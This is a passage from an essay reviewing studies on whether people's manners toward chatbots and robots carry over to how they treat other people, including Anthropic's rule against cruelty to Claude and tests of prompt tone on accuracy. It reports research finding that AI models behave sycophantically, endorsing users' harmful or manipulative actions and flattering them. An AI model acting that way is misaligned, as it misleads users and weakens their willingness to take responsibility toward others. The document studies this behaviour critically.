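The second estimate is more trustworthy. In the first study, people who had played with a bot were more likely to doubt that their next partner was real, and they were always paired with someone who had also played with a bot. In the second study, Harrell and Traeger paired people at random, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

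The first partner's behaviour also affected how people treated the next person, whether they thought that partner was a bot or a human. People cooperated more after a partner that used tit for tat or always cooperated than after one that chose at random. In the second study, this benefit had faded by about halfway through the ten rounds. After a partner that always defected, people started out cooperating normally but became less cooperative as the game went on.

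An earlier experiment suggested that a helpful machine might have the opposite effect. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2024) describes a study by Velez and colleagues in which 184 people played a video game and then could give credits to a stranger. When a computer-controlled player had helped them, they expected less from the stranger and gave less. Harrell and Traeger's result is better evidence on this point because they had more than twenty times as many participants and replicated it.

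Harrell and Traeger did not randomly assign participants to treat the bot well or badly. They did adjust for how much each person had cooperated in the first game, and believing their partner was a bot still made a difference. This adjustment is a poor substitute for random assignment, but it suggests that people were not just repeating a habit of defecting.

The questionnaire in the second study supports this. After learning who their partner was but before the first move, participants expecting a bot reported less compassion for it and less effort to see things from its point of view. This difference statistically accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation with a person. So part of the effect may begin before people interact with the bot, and resolving to be civil to it might not prevent that.

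### Habits of speech and beliefs about minds

*Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "norm leakage" for the worry about practising bad manners on machines. The paper presents a hypothesis and reviews other people's experiments, but reports no new data.

Gu and colleagues argue that a chatbot replies at once, does what the user asks however curt the request, and never needs an apology. Users therefore learn that terse commands work and practise giving them many times a day. Gu and colleagues predict that some of this style will carry over into how people write to one another, what they expect in return and how they judge other people's work. They acknowledge that nobody knows how large or lasting the effect is, that some users may practise patience with AI, and that messaging apps were already making people brief.

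Most of the cited evidence does not test whether habits of communication carry over from machines to people. Tey and colleagues measured a rating, and Harrell and Traeger measured moves in a game. Neither team reported whether participants wrote more curtly to a person afterwards. Gu and colleagues propose studies that would follow people over time and compare how they use AI with how their language toward people changes. That would be a direct test, although people who are becoming more impatient for other reasons might become curter with both AI and people.

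Gu and colleagues want companies to design chatbots that stay respectful without being subservient, answer demeaning messages calmly and firmly, and make it obvious when a customer moves from an AI to a human. They say they are not claiming that politeness toward AI is valuable in itself.

Guingrich and Graziano's 2024 paper is also theoretical, and it gives a more specific account of why behaviour would carry over. People use schemas, or mental models of what a mind is like, to understand one another. If a user perceives a chatbot as conscious, the chatbot activates the same schema that a person would, even if the user would deny that it has a mind. Whatever the user does to the chatbot then becomes practice for dealing with people. On this account, kindness should carry over as well as cruelty, and both should carry over more as machines come to seem more conscious.

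This account does not fit the caption and cooperation experiments very well. In both, people treated others worse after dealing with a partner they believed was *not* human. On the schema account, someone who thinks of a bot as a mere program should find it easier to keep their treatment of bots separate from their treatment of people. Guingrich and Graziano could reply that participants unconsciously saw a mind in the bot anyway. That is possible, but the account would then need a way to predict who will be affected.

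### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) later ran a trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The researchers gave the Replika users no prompts, so that they would talk to it naturally. They checked time-stamped screenshots to confirm that people did the task, and 155 participants finished.

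The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (measured by a questionnaire on topics such as belonging to a community), or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game players did on days 7 and 14, but this difference was gone by day 21.

Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also said that it had affected their social lives more, a fairly strong correlation (0.52). Guingrich and Graziano present this as a possible cause for concern, but the people who humanised Replika most reported better effects on their relationships. The same people supplied both ratings, so someone enthusiastic about the app might have scored it highly on everything. The word-game players showed a weaker correlation of the same kind (0.33), even though Wordle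 is not a plausible case of a game affecting friendships by seeming conscious. On the separate social health questionnaire, seeing Replika as humanlike made no detectable difference.

This is the longest of the experiments on carry-over, and its main result is reassuring. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on Taylor's caption. It also relied on participants' accounts of their own relationships and didn't include their families' accounts, so it might have missed users who had become short-tempered without noticing.

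### When a machine seems human, people may seem less so

Hye-young Kim of the London School of Economics and Ann McGill studied whether machines that appear to have feelings make people seem more like machines. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes their five main experiments. In one, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were more supportive of treating employees harshly, such as by replacing hot meals with shakes and making workers wear tracking devices.

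Kim and McGill think this happens because people mentally group an emotional machine with human beings but still see it as having less of a mind, so including it lowers their idea of what the whole group is like. A further experiment with 451 people supported this. When the researchers described the dancing robot as having superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, it instead made people seem more human, apparently because viewers contrasted themselves with a machine so obviously different.

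In an experiment with 651 people, those who read about a therapy program that responded to subtle emotions went on to describe human beings in more dehumanising terms than a control group did. Those who read about a program that excelled at medical diagnosis responded no differently from the control group.

Two experiments involved real choices. In one, people who had read about harsh working conditions at Amazon were more likely to choose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one if they had also read an article that described AI as emotionally capable. In the other, people who read about an emotionally skilled virtual assistant were less likely to donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human agents. Both results have other possible explanations. An article about impressive AI might make a technology company more appealing, and an assistant that can soothe angry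 customers might make the human agents seem less in need of help. Neither explanation would account for the results on workers' meals or the questionnaires about humanness.

Joanna Bryson warned in 2010 that humanising robots would further dehumanise people, and these experiments are some of the best evidence that she was right. They may also be a reason not to treat AI as humanlike. If thanking a chatbot every day makes it seem to have feelings, such courtesy could slightly lower a user's regard for people.

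But whether speaking politely to a machine affects how much feeling people attribute to it has not been tested. Kim and McGill varied how the machine behaved or how they described it, but not how participants spoke to it. Researchers could test this by assigning users to say "please" to a chatbot for a few weeks and then asking how much feeling they attribute to it. Kim and McGill's experiments apply more directly to design, where they support Flattery's rule that machines should appear as little sentient as possible.

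Kim and McGill's results are compatible with those of Tey and colleagues because the studies made different comparisons. Tey and colleagues compared a partner known to be an AI with a human one, while Kim and McGill compared an emotional machine with a less emotional one. People could treat others best after dealing with a human, somewhat worse after dealing with a plain machine, and worse still after dealing with a machine that seems to have feelings. The caption experiment is therefore not a good reason to think of chatbots as more human.

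### Children and voice assistants

Well before chatbots became common, parents began to worry about the manners that voice assistants were teaching children. In 2018 Amazon introduced an optional feature called Magic Word. According to Adweek, it had Alexa respond encouragingly when a child's request included "please". Google followed with Pretty Please. If a child politely asked for a five-minute timer, the assistant might thank them for "asking so nicely" before starting it.

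Arora, a doctor who co-wrote an opinion piece on the subject, doubts that devices can do much of this teaching. In Nautilus, Arora points out that an adult would usually remind a child who forgot to say "please", which a smart device can't do. An adult's answer to a child's question also tends to start a conversation, where much of the learning happens.

Researchers could test these features by switching Magic Word on in randomly chosen homes and having observers record how often the children said "please" to people. The observers would not know which homes had the feature on. The experiment would avoid the ethical obstacle because nobody would have to abuse anything.

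The existing evidence is less conclusive. Guingrich and Graziano's 2024 review cites a study that followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks. The researchers reported that children gave loud commands in an aggressive tone, which often carried over into conversations with family and friends. One parent said their son shouted when ignored because he thought that "as Google responds to such a tone, I would too." The parent knows the child, and the explanation is plausible. But children also shouted at their parents before smart speakers existed, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much the device added.

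*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Alexis Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a conversational agent taught 22 children to say the made-up word "bungo" when the agent spoke too slowly. The researchers then checked whether the children used the word with people. GeekWire reports that 68% of the children used it with their parents, and that about half used it at home over the next day. Only 18%, or four children, used it with a researcher they did not know.

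Children can evidently carry habits of speech from an agent over to a parent. But Hiniker says the children were playing with their parents and had not started to treat them like robots (University of Washington, 2021). With a stranger, most followed the usual rule against interrupting. These children seem to have understood that different listeners call for different behaviour, a skill that people who argue for spillover tend to overlook. However, the word was a novelty they had learned in one session. A year of shouting at a smart speaker could affect a child's tone of voice in ways the child would not treat as a game, and Hiniker accepts that subtler influences are possible.

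Adults have more settled habits. For *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and how polite they were to digital assistants. According to BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019), the researchers had expected the way people treated assistants to affect how they treated each other, but found little reason to worry. Gaskin concluded that adults don't need to say "please" and "thank you" to an assistant.

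That advice may be right, but the study can't establish it, because Burton and Gaskin measured people's manners without trying to change them. The assistants of 2019 were also much less like conversational partners than today's chatbots. Burton and Gaskin suspected that adults did not see Siri as enough of a person for their manners toward it to carry over to people. They expected stronger effects in children and with more expressive robots, but had studied neither.

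### When the machine's conduct is the cause

Some of the clearest effects of dealing with machines on how people treat one another have little to do with how people treat the machines. Harrell and Traeger's defecting bots are one example. *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* (Longoni 2025) describes experiments in which people whom an AI had treated unfairly were then less willing to punish a person who had wronged somebody else. Longoni and her co-authors call this "AI-induced indifference".

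Flattery can have a similar effect. In a 2026 *Science* paper summarised by Gu and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues tested eleven AI models for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when users described manipulating or harming someone. In experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more confident in their own judgement. Participants also preferred and trusted the sycophantic models more.

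A user could be courteous throughout a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot and still come away less willing to apologise to a friend. Fixing this is mainly up to the company that trains the model. Gu and colleagues think that sycophancy also worsens norm leakage, because a chatbot that agrees with everything gives users no practice in justifying themselves or making amends. That is reasonable, but Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of the model's replies, not the effect of the user's manners.

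### Whether helping an AI benefits the helper

Being kind to a machine might be worthwhile because it makes the person feel better. Helping other people often does this, and *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether helping an AI does too. In the online experiment, a chatbot called Chati said it was designing a messaging app and asked participants for their opinions. A control group of 36 people skipped this part. The final sample contained 295 people.

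Loneliness fell by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale among those who helped and by 0.16 among those who did not. Helping made no significant overall difference to self-esteem or to positive or negative feelings. The benefits were larger when Chati explained how the answers would be useful, and when it told participants they were free to refuse. A friendly chat about music and films beforehand added no clear benefit, which is surprising if people gain from helping because they feel close to the one they help.

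Zhu and colleagues' result on loneliness is less convincing because they excluded 93 people who declined to help. The control group was never asked for help, so it still included people who would have declined. This may partly explain why people who were free to refuse seemed to benefit most. Helpers also had a longer conversation than the control group, with a partner that asked for their views and thanked them. People may enjoy being asked for an opinion whether or not they think of answering as help.

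Even if the benefit is real, it would come from helping, which takes effort and has a purpose, and it might not extend to adding "please" to a request. The user's reason to help would also be self-interested, and other activities could serve that interest equally well. Someone who wants to feel less lonely could help a neighbour, who would benefit too.

### Violent games, cruelty to animals and catching rudeness

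Direct evidence is scarce, so people on both sides argue from better-studied behaviour, most often playing violent games. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed young people over time and found that those who played violent games more often became slightly more physically aggressive later, even after accounting for their initial aggression. But Kühn and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V* every day for two months, play the peaceful game *The Sims 3*, or play nothing, and found no meaningful increase in aggression.

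These results suggest that any effect of violent games is small. Kühn and colleagues' trial also shows that the month-long chatbot experiment is feasible. But the game studies are an imperfect guide to what it would find, because players act as characters while chatbot users speak as themselves.

Cruelty to animals has a much stronger association with violence toward people. Arluke and colleagues (1999) compared 153 people who had abused animals with 153 of their neighbours. The abusers were far more likely to have committed violent crimes, and also more likely to have committed property and drug offences. If cruelty hardened people, it should usually have come before the violence, but it was no more likely to come before than after. The findings fit better with a general antisocial tendency, which would make cruelty more a warning sign than a cause. The comparison with chatbots is also limited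 because the animals, unlike chatbots, suffered.

Rudeness seems to spread from person to person. Scientific American's *Rude Behavior Spreads Like a Disease* describes an experiment by Foulk's team in which an actor arrived late and the experimenter either turned her away politely or berated her in front of the participants. The participants then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. According to The Psychologist, those who had seen her berated were especially fast at recognising words related to rudeness, such as "pushy". People who have rudeness on their minds may be more likely to see it in an ambiguous remark and to be rude in return.

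In that experiment, people caught rudeness by watching someone else be humiliated. The closest parallel is a person who overhears a colleague abusing a chatbot, like the bystanders who watched customers mistreat service robots. A chatbot that was rude to its users might also start a chain of rudeness. Typing an insult could conceivably have the same effect on the person typing it, but Foulk's team did not test that.

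### Letting off steam

Some people would argue that insulting a chatbot is good for other people because it releases the user's anger. Guingrich and Graziano call this relief, as opposed to practice. They discuss the designer Michal Luria's proposal for "cathartic objects" that people can take their anger out on. One is a cushion that vibrates when someone stabs it with a sharp tool, and shakes harder as more tools go in. Luria suggests that an object that reacts as if in pain may bring more relief than one that does nothing.

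Research on anger gives little support to this idea. Bushman (2002) provoked 600 students with insulting comments on their essays, supposedly from another student. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some while thinking about getting fit, and others sat quietly. When they later had the chance to blast the other student with noise, those who had thought about that student while hitting the bag were the most aggressive, and those who had sat quietly were the least. A review of 154 studies by Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) found that activities that calm the body, such as slow breathing, reduce anger, while activities that excite it generally do not.

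Of these comparisons, Bushman's experiment comes closest to the ideal test because he randomly assigned people to mistreat an object without moral status and then measured how they treated a person. But the bag did not respond to them, and its effect on aggression seemed to depend on what people were thinking about while they hit it. None of this research involved a chatbot, so Guingrich and Graziano go too far when they infer that bullying one would *only* increase aggression toward other people.

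If the man with the broken spreadsheet is angry with a colleague and takes it out on the chatbot, he may well be ruder when he next speaks to her. If only the formulas annoy him, there is less reason to expect this, but also little reason to think that insulting the chatbot will calm him down.

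## Surveys, field observation and company rules

Surveys and observation in public places are better than laboratory experiments at showing how people choose to treat machines. But pollsters and observers can't assign anyone to be rude, so they have even more trouble than experimenters finding out how rudeness to machines affects people.

### How people say they speak to AI

Two results that the website TechRadar published in November 2026 look hard to reconcile. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) reported the figure in its title and added that some people apologise. Ten days later, *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reported that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one.

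The surveys covered different countries, but one person could truthfully give both answers. Cawley's third includes people who have sworn at a chatbot once in three years as well as those who do it every evening, so rare behaviour can produce a large figure. Shao and colleagues' classifier rated the user rude in only 0.9% of conversations with Claude. If every conversation carried that same chance of rudeness, a third of users would have been rude at least once after about 45 conversations. It would take longer in practice because some users are much ruder than others, but the two figures don't conflict.

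The same classifier rated only 6% of conversations polite or deferential, far below the 70% of Britons in the poll. People may overstate their manners to pollsters. But the poll counted people rather than conversations, and someone who says "thanks" in one conversation out of fifteen can honestly say that they do it. The Claude users in those two weeks were also not a sample of the British public.

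Estimates of how many people are polite to AI vary widely with who is asked and how. In Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, 67% of British adults who use AI tools say they "always" or "sometimes" use polite language. In a mid-2025 YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, 43% said they regularly say "please" or "thank you", according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026) reports that 23% said they thank tools such as ChatGPT in a poll of 1,500 UK adults for Moonpig, an online greeting-card company. That figure counts only thanks, and the poll presumably included many people who never use such tools.

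At the other extreme, Talker Research polled 2,000 American office workers who use AI and found that 86% say "please" and "thank you" to it, though only 27% do so every time. TripleTen, which commissioned that poll, sells training in technology skills, and Moonpig sells thank-you cards. Both firms had an interest in questions that would produce a quotable answer, though this doesn't make either result false.

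The reasons people give for being polite to AI also depend on how the question is worded. An earlier survey, reported in TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, found that 82% of polite American users were polite because it is "nice", and 18% in case of an AI uprising. Those shares add up to 100%, so respondents probably had to pick one of the two and could not answer that politeness gets better results. When Ipsos asked about results, 36% thought that politeness makes a helpful output more likely. One of Talker Research's respondents agreed, while another gave a reason similar to Kant's: "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot."

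Few of these reasons depend on the machine having feelings. Ipsos found that 64% of Britons disagree that AI can feel emotion, so many polite users presumably don't think rudeness would hurt the AI's feelings. Among Americans in the TechRadar survey who were impolite to AI, two-fifths saw no point in courtesy and the rest wanted to keep their requests short.

According to InternetUA's *Не дякуйте ШІ* (2026), citing Tom's Hardware, draft British government guidance advises civil servants to save computing resources by not sending a chatbot a separate message of thanks after it answers. The guidance does not rule out a "please" in the original request.

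None of these polls can show that rudeness to machines harms people, because they record how people say they treat chatbots but not how the same people treat their colleagues. Even if a poll found that people who insult chatbots also snap at colleagues, a short temper could explain both habits. The office worker who worries about training herself to be rude may be predicting her own behavior correctly, but the number of people who share her worry isn't evidence that it is justified.

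### Robots attacked in public

In the summer of 2014 a robot called hitchBOT crossed Canada by asking strangers for lifts. David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller, Canadian communication researchers, had built it from a plastic bucket, foam limbs and rubber boots. It could hold a simple conversation but could not walk, so it depended on the people it met. It later travelled in Germany and the Netherlands. In August 2015, about two weeks after it set out across the United States, somebody in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms and left the rest in the street.

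The attack on hitchBOT made news around the world, and people still cite it as a sign of how humans treat robots. But nobody publicly identified the attacker, so we don't know whether they hated robots, were drunk or wanted the parts, or how they treated people afterwards. A single attack is also very weak evidence of how common such attacks are. Dozens of drivers had picked the robot up and passed it on safely, and most of them never made the news. Overall, hitchBOT's travels are better evidence of kindness to robots than of cruelty, although some of the kindness probably came from the fun of meeting a celebrity.

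The attacker clearly did something wrong, but the case is a poor test of the arguments about character because simpler objections apply. The robot belonged to someone else, and destroying it spoiled a project that many people were enjoying. If Smith and Zeller had smashed hitchBOT themselves in private, only the arguments about character would remain, and far fewer people would have been upset.

Researchers in Japan put Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot about as tall as a child, in a shopping centre, where children blocked its path, insulted it and sometimes kicked and punched it. For *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine whose abuse had been serious. The children's answers suggested that they were curious about how the robot would react, or simply enjoyed abusing it. Most described it as humanlike, and about half thought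 it could perceive the abuse.

This result counts against the hope that a humanlike appearance will protect robots. If Guingrich and Graziano are right that people who perceive a mind in a machine are practising whatever they do to it, these children were practising abuse on something they saw as close to a person. But Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had abused the robot, so they couldn't tell whether children who treated it gently saw it as any less human. Curiosity is also a fairly innocent motive, and a five-year-old who blocks a robot's way to see what it will do might do the same to a cat or a younger brother.

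In a related study, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) programmed the robot to estimate how likely abuse was, based on the people around it, and to head toward adults when the risk was high. Children then abused it less, as one would expect if they knew their parents would disapprove, which makes the abuse look like ordinary naughtiness. To find out whether abusing the robot harmed the children, researchers would have had to compare how they later treated their classmates with how similar children who had never met the robot treated theirs.

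### Assistants with women's voices

The American versions of Apple's, Amazon's and Microsoft's voice assistants all launched with a woman's voice by default. Critics worried that users would get used to ordering around and insulting a female-voiced assistant that always obeyed and never objected. If this habit carried over to how users treated women, it would harm women who had never used the assistant and might not know that the user had one.

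A man who insults only assistants that sound like women already expresses contempt for women, as the butler's owner in Sparrow's example expresses racism. The claim that the assistant *reinforces* this contempt is causal, so it requires evidence about how people treat women.

In 2019, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, published *I'd Blush If I Could*, which made famous the claim that AI assistants' submissive replies to abuse reinforce the idea that women are obliging and will put up with poor treatment. The title was Siri's reply to a user who called it a sexist name. The report recommends that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage gendered insults. Its evidence on harassment came largely from journalists who had insulted several assistants and written down the replies. Some of them were indefensible, but nobody had measured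 whether the replies changed the users.

De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) analysed conversations with Jabberwacky, an early chatbot, and found that 10% of the word stems reflected abusive language and that about 11% of the sample concerned hard-core sex. These rates are far above those in recent logs, probably because people talked to Jabberwacky for fun rather than for help with a task. In 2012 the same researchers reported that chatbots presented as female attracted more sexual remarks and swearing than those presented as male. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) sent sexually harassing messages to a range of systems and examined the replies. Commercial assistants mostly avoided answering, while some chatbots trained on conversations gave replies that a user could take as flirting.

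The comparison of female and male chatbots is the most relevant of these findings. It suggests that users bring attitudes about women to their chats with machines, but it doesn't show that the chats make those attitudes worse. To test that, researchers would need to give some people an assistant with a woman's voice and others the same assistant with a man's voice, then compare how the two groups treated women at work.

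Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues studied people who witness the abuse in a 2022 experiment, reported in *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*. They showed each of 417 people, mostly young adults, one of four 11-second videos. In each video, a man thrust a victim against a table and then suffocated it, first with a plastic bag and then a rope. The victim was a man, a woman, or a small humanoid robot with stereotypically masculine or feminine features.

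Viewers reported more distress and sympathy when the victim was human. They also reported more when the victim looked female, whether human or robot. Men were less distressed than other participants, and they found the abuse funnier when the victim was a robot than when it was a human. Viewers who scored higher on a measure of hostile sexism tended to feel less sympathy and more amusement.

Garcia Goo and colleagues warn that abusing female-looking robots could become a way to assert men's dominance over women. That may be true, but their results give it only mixed support. Viewers minded the abuse more when the robot looked female, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a feminine appearance made abuse seem normal. The link with sexism reflects opinions that viewers probably held before watching the eleven-second video. The researchers measured those opinions only once, so they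 could not tell whether the video had changed them.

The experiment does provide evidence of a more immediate harm, because people who had recently suffered psychological aggression tended to be more upset by the video. Abusing a robot in front of other people can therefore distress someone who has already been mistreated, which is a good reason not to do it.

Companies can also address much of the worry about gender without changing how users treat assistants. In 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and began asking new users to choose a voice. If the problem is that an assistant sounds like an obedient woman, changing its voice or its obedience should help more than persuading people to say "please".

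### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The company said it would apply the ban only in extreme cases where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", CBS News reported the next day in *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. Anthropic exempted common forms of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing the models.

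These exemptions cover most of the people discussed so far. The man who called his chatbot a useless idiot did it once, out of frustration, and the novelist who types a bullying husband's lines is exploring a dark creative theme. The rule targets the tormentor, who types the same lines evening after evening because he likes to see the chatbot beg. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) points out that the announcement sets no precise threshold for when repeated behaviour counts as cruelty. A moderator would have particular trouble telling the tormentor from the novelist.

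Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists the ban last among its examples of cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct. Most of the other items protect people, for example by forbidding users to bully someone or promote self-harm, and one forbids glorifying cruelty to animals. The policy applies to everyone who sends input to Claude, including developers and the customers of companies that build products on Claude.

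The main means of enforcing the rule predates it: in August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), the model should do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or if the user asks it to. It should not do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After the model ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it but can immediately start another, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

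Reporters disagreed about whether a cruel user could also lose their account. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, wrote that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users. The rule itself does not, but Anthropic reserves a general power to warn, limit, suspend or terminate the access of anyone it suspects of breaking any part of the policy. It may need that power to enforce the rule everywhere, because Tech Times UK reports that the conversation-ending feature works on Claude.ai and Claude Code, so a user who torments Claude through another company's app may never encounter it.

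### Anthropic's reason and the critics' replies

Anthropic's policy states the rule without giving a reason for it. The company says the policy as a whole is meant to prevent "real-world harm", but doesn't specify whether that means harm to the model, the user or someone else. It gave its clearest statement of a reason in 2025, when it said it had developed the conversation-ending feature mainly as part of its work on potential AI welfare. It was highly uncertain whether Claude had moral status, and wanted low-cost ways to reduce the risk in case Claude did. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown what the company called apparent distress with users who kept seeking harmful content, and had tended to end harmful conversations when it could.

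This is a precaution based on a possible direct duty to the model. Anthropic added that the feature had "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards", but did not say that abusing Claude might make users crueller to people. Tech Times UK reports that the company described the new rule as an extension of its approach to abusive conversations, so the rule most likely has the same basis. The policy lists the rule beside bans on bullying people and glorifying animal cruelty. That placement would fit an indirect duty equally well, but it is weak evidence of the company's motive.

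Many of the replies were mocking. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* imagined the company's outrage at a chatbot typing "Ow". Anthropic's argument was that nobody can yet be certain that chatbots can't be wronged. Ridicule doesn't answer that argument, though anyone who is certain should agree that there is no one to protect. Prada (2026), in *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*, raised the question of how technology companies treat people. That would be a serious objection if protecting Claude diverted money or attention from protecting people, but a rule that affects only extreme cases and relies mostly on an existing feature probably takes very little of either.

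A better objection is that the rule encourages people to treat machines as though they had human feelings. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported warnings of this. Ross (2026), who trains teachers to use AI, makes the point about schools in *Should Students Be Polite to AI?* He expects that students who face punishment for antisocial behaviour toward a chatbot will begin to equate chatbots with humans. A chatbot that ends an abusive conversation can also look as if it has taken offence.

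This objection should worry people who care about human beings for their own sake. In Kim and McGill's experiments, machines that seemed to have feelings led people to see other people as less human. Kim and McGill did not test rules about how to treat machines, so we can't confidently predict that Anthropic's rule will have this effect. But the rule could conceivably make users a little kinder to Claude while slightly lowering their opinion of people.

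### Whether an indirect duty could justify the same rule

If Anthropic became certain that Claude has no moral status, the precautionary reason for the rule would disappear, and the company would have to drop it or justify it another way.

The scope of the rule would need little change. Like Kant's remarks on animals, it allows harsh treatment that serves a purpose but forbids pointless cruelty. Its emphasis on sustained behaviour also suits an argument about habits. An argument about contempt for women would support a different rule, which would forbid even a short burst of sexual insults at a chatbot playing a woman but might allow weeks of swearing at a chatbot playing no particular character.

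It is harder to explain why a company should enforce the rule. If tormenting Claude made people cruel to others, Anthropic would have the same kind of reason to stop it as a bar has to stop serving a man who gets violent when drunk. But the evidence that abusing a chatbot makes people crueller is far weaker than the evidence bar owners have about drunk men. If the objection is only that the abuse expresses a vice, the user has a reason to stop, but it isn't obvious that Anthropic should concern itself with faults he shows only in private.

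Anthropic could reply that it is involved because its model writes the victim's lines. A tattooist may refuse to ink a slur on a customer's arm, even though the arm is his and he plans to keep it covered. She doesn't need to prove that the tattoo will make him more hateful, only that she has good reason not to take part. This seems to me the most promising basis for the rule if Claude cannot be wronged, but it justifies declining to take part in the cruelty more easily than it justifies punishing the user.

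Schools have a stronger case than software companies for requiring civility to chatbots, because forming pupils' characters is part of a teacher's job and other children are usually watching. Ross thinks that abusive habits practised on a chatbot can carry over to classmates and teachers, but he doubts that schools need a special rule, since a pupil who spends an hour abusing a chatbot is already breaking rules against disruption and wasting resources. He uses polite language when he demonstrates a chatbot to students, and he thinks teachers who do this should explain why, since students might otherwise conclude that a chatbot deserves courtesy for the same reasons a person does.

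The way Anthropic enforces its rule fits precaution about the model's possible distress better than concern for the user's habits. The model can end an abusive conversation, but the user can start another within seconds. A company trying to change the user's habits might make him wait a day.

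## Controlled tests of whether polite or rude prompts change accuracy and cost

More than a third of the people Ipsos polled thought that politeness gets better answers from a chatbot. Researchers can test this directly because they can send a model thousands of insults without upsetting human volunteers or raising objections from an ethics board.

### How the tests work

In most of the tests, researchers take a set of questions with known answers, usually multiple-choice, and write several versions of each, called tone conditions, that are meant to differ only in tone. A polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" A program sends every version to the model, usually several times, and calculates accuracy, the share of correct answers.

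Using the same questions in every condition keeps the difficulty equal across tones. Researchers repeat the runs because a model's output is partly random, so its answer to the same question may vary from run to run.

The hardest part of these tests is changing only the tone. "Please take your time over this" is more polite than "Answer this now, idiot", but it also tells the model to be careful rather than quick. If the first prompt gets better answers, the reason could be the courtesy or the instruction to take time.

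### The rudest prompts and the models of 2023

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. They had native speakers rank the prompts to check the order. The politest English prompt began "Could you please answer the question below?" The rudest called the model a "scum bag" and added, "And you know what will happen if I see any reasons." The English questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-option questions in 57 subjects, so guessing would score about 25%.

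GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% with the politest prompt and 51.9% with the rudest. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, which is barely better than guessing. GPT-4 scored highest and was least affected, with 75.8% for the politest prompt and 76.5% for the rudest. Its best score, 79.1%, came from a plain command.

Almost all of Llama's fall came between the second-rudest prompt, where it scored 51.3%, and the rudest, where it scored 28.4%. The second-rudest prompt was a blunt order with no insult, so the insult and the threat in the rudest prompt lowered the score much more than leaving out "please" did. Yin and colleagues also tested Llama before Meta had trained it to behave as a chatbot. That version scored 51.2% on the rudest prompt, so the later training seems to have made the model this sensitive to rudeness. In another part of the study, the chatbot version often refused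 to respond to the rudest prompts. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test, so refusals may partly explain the 28.4% score.

Extreme politeness did not reliably improve scores. In Chinese, GPT-3.5 got its second-lowest score with the most polite prompt. In Japanese, it got its highest score with the second-rudest prompt. Yin and colleagues suggest that Chinese exam questions rarely contain polite requests, so models have less training on questions phrased that way.

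The prompts also differed in how strongly they discouraged the model from giving reasons. The politest one said it didn't need to give any, while the rudest threatened it if it did. Models of that period often did better when they worked through a problem in writing, so some of the apparent benefit of politeness may have come from being allowed to explain.

### Two questions out of fifty

In the best-known test, by contrast, accuracy rose as prompts became ruder. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, used ChatGPT's research tool to generate fifty questions in mathematics, science and history, and put them to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in five tones. Average accuracy over ten runs was 80.8% for very polite prompts, 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude.

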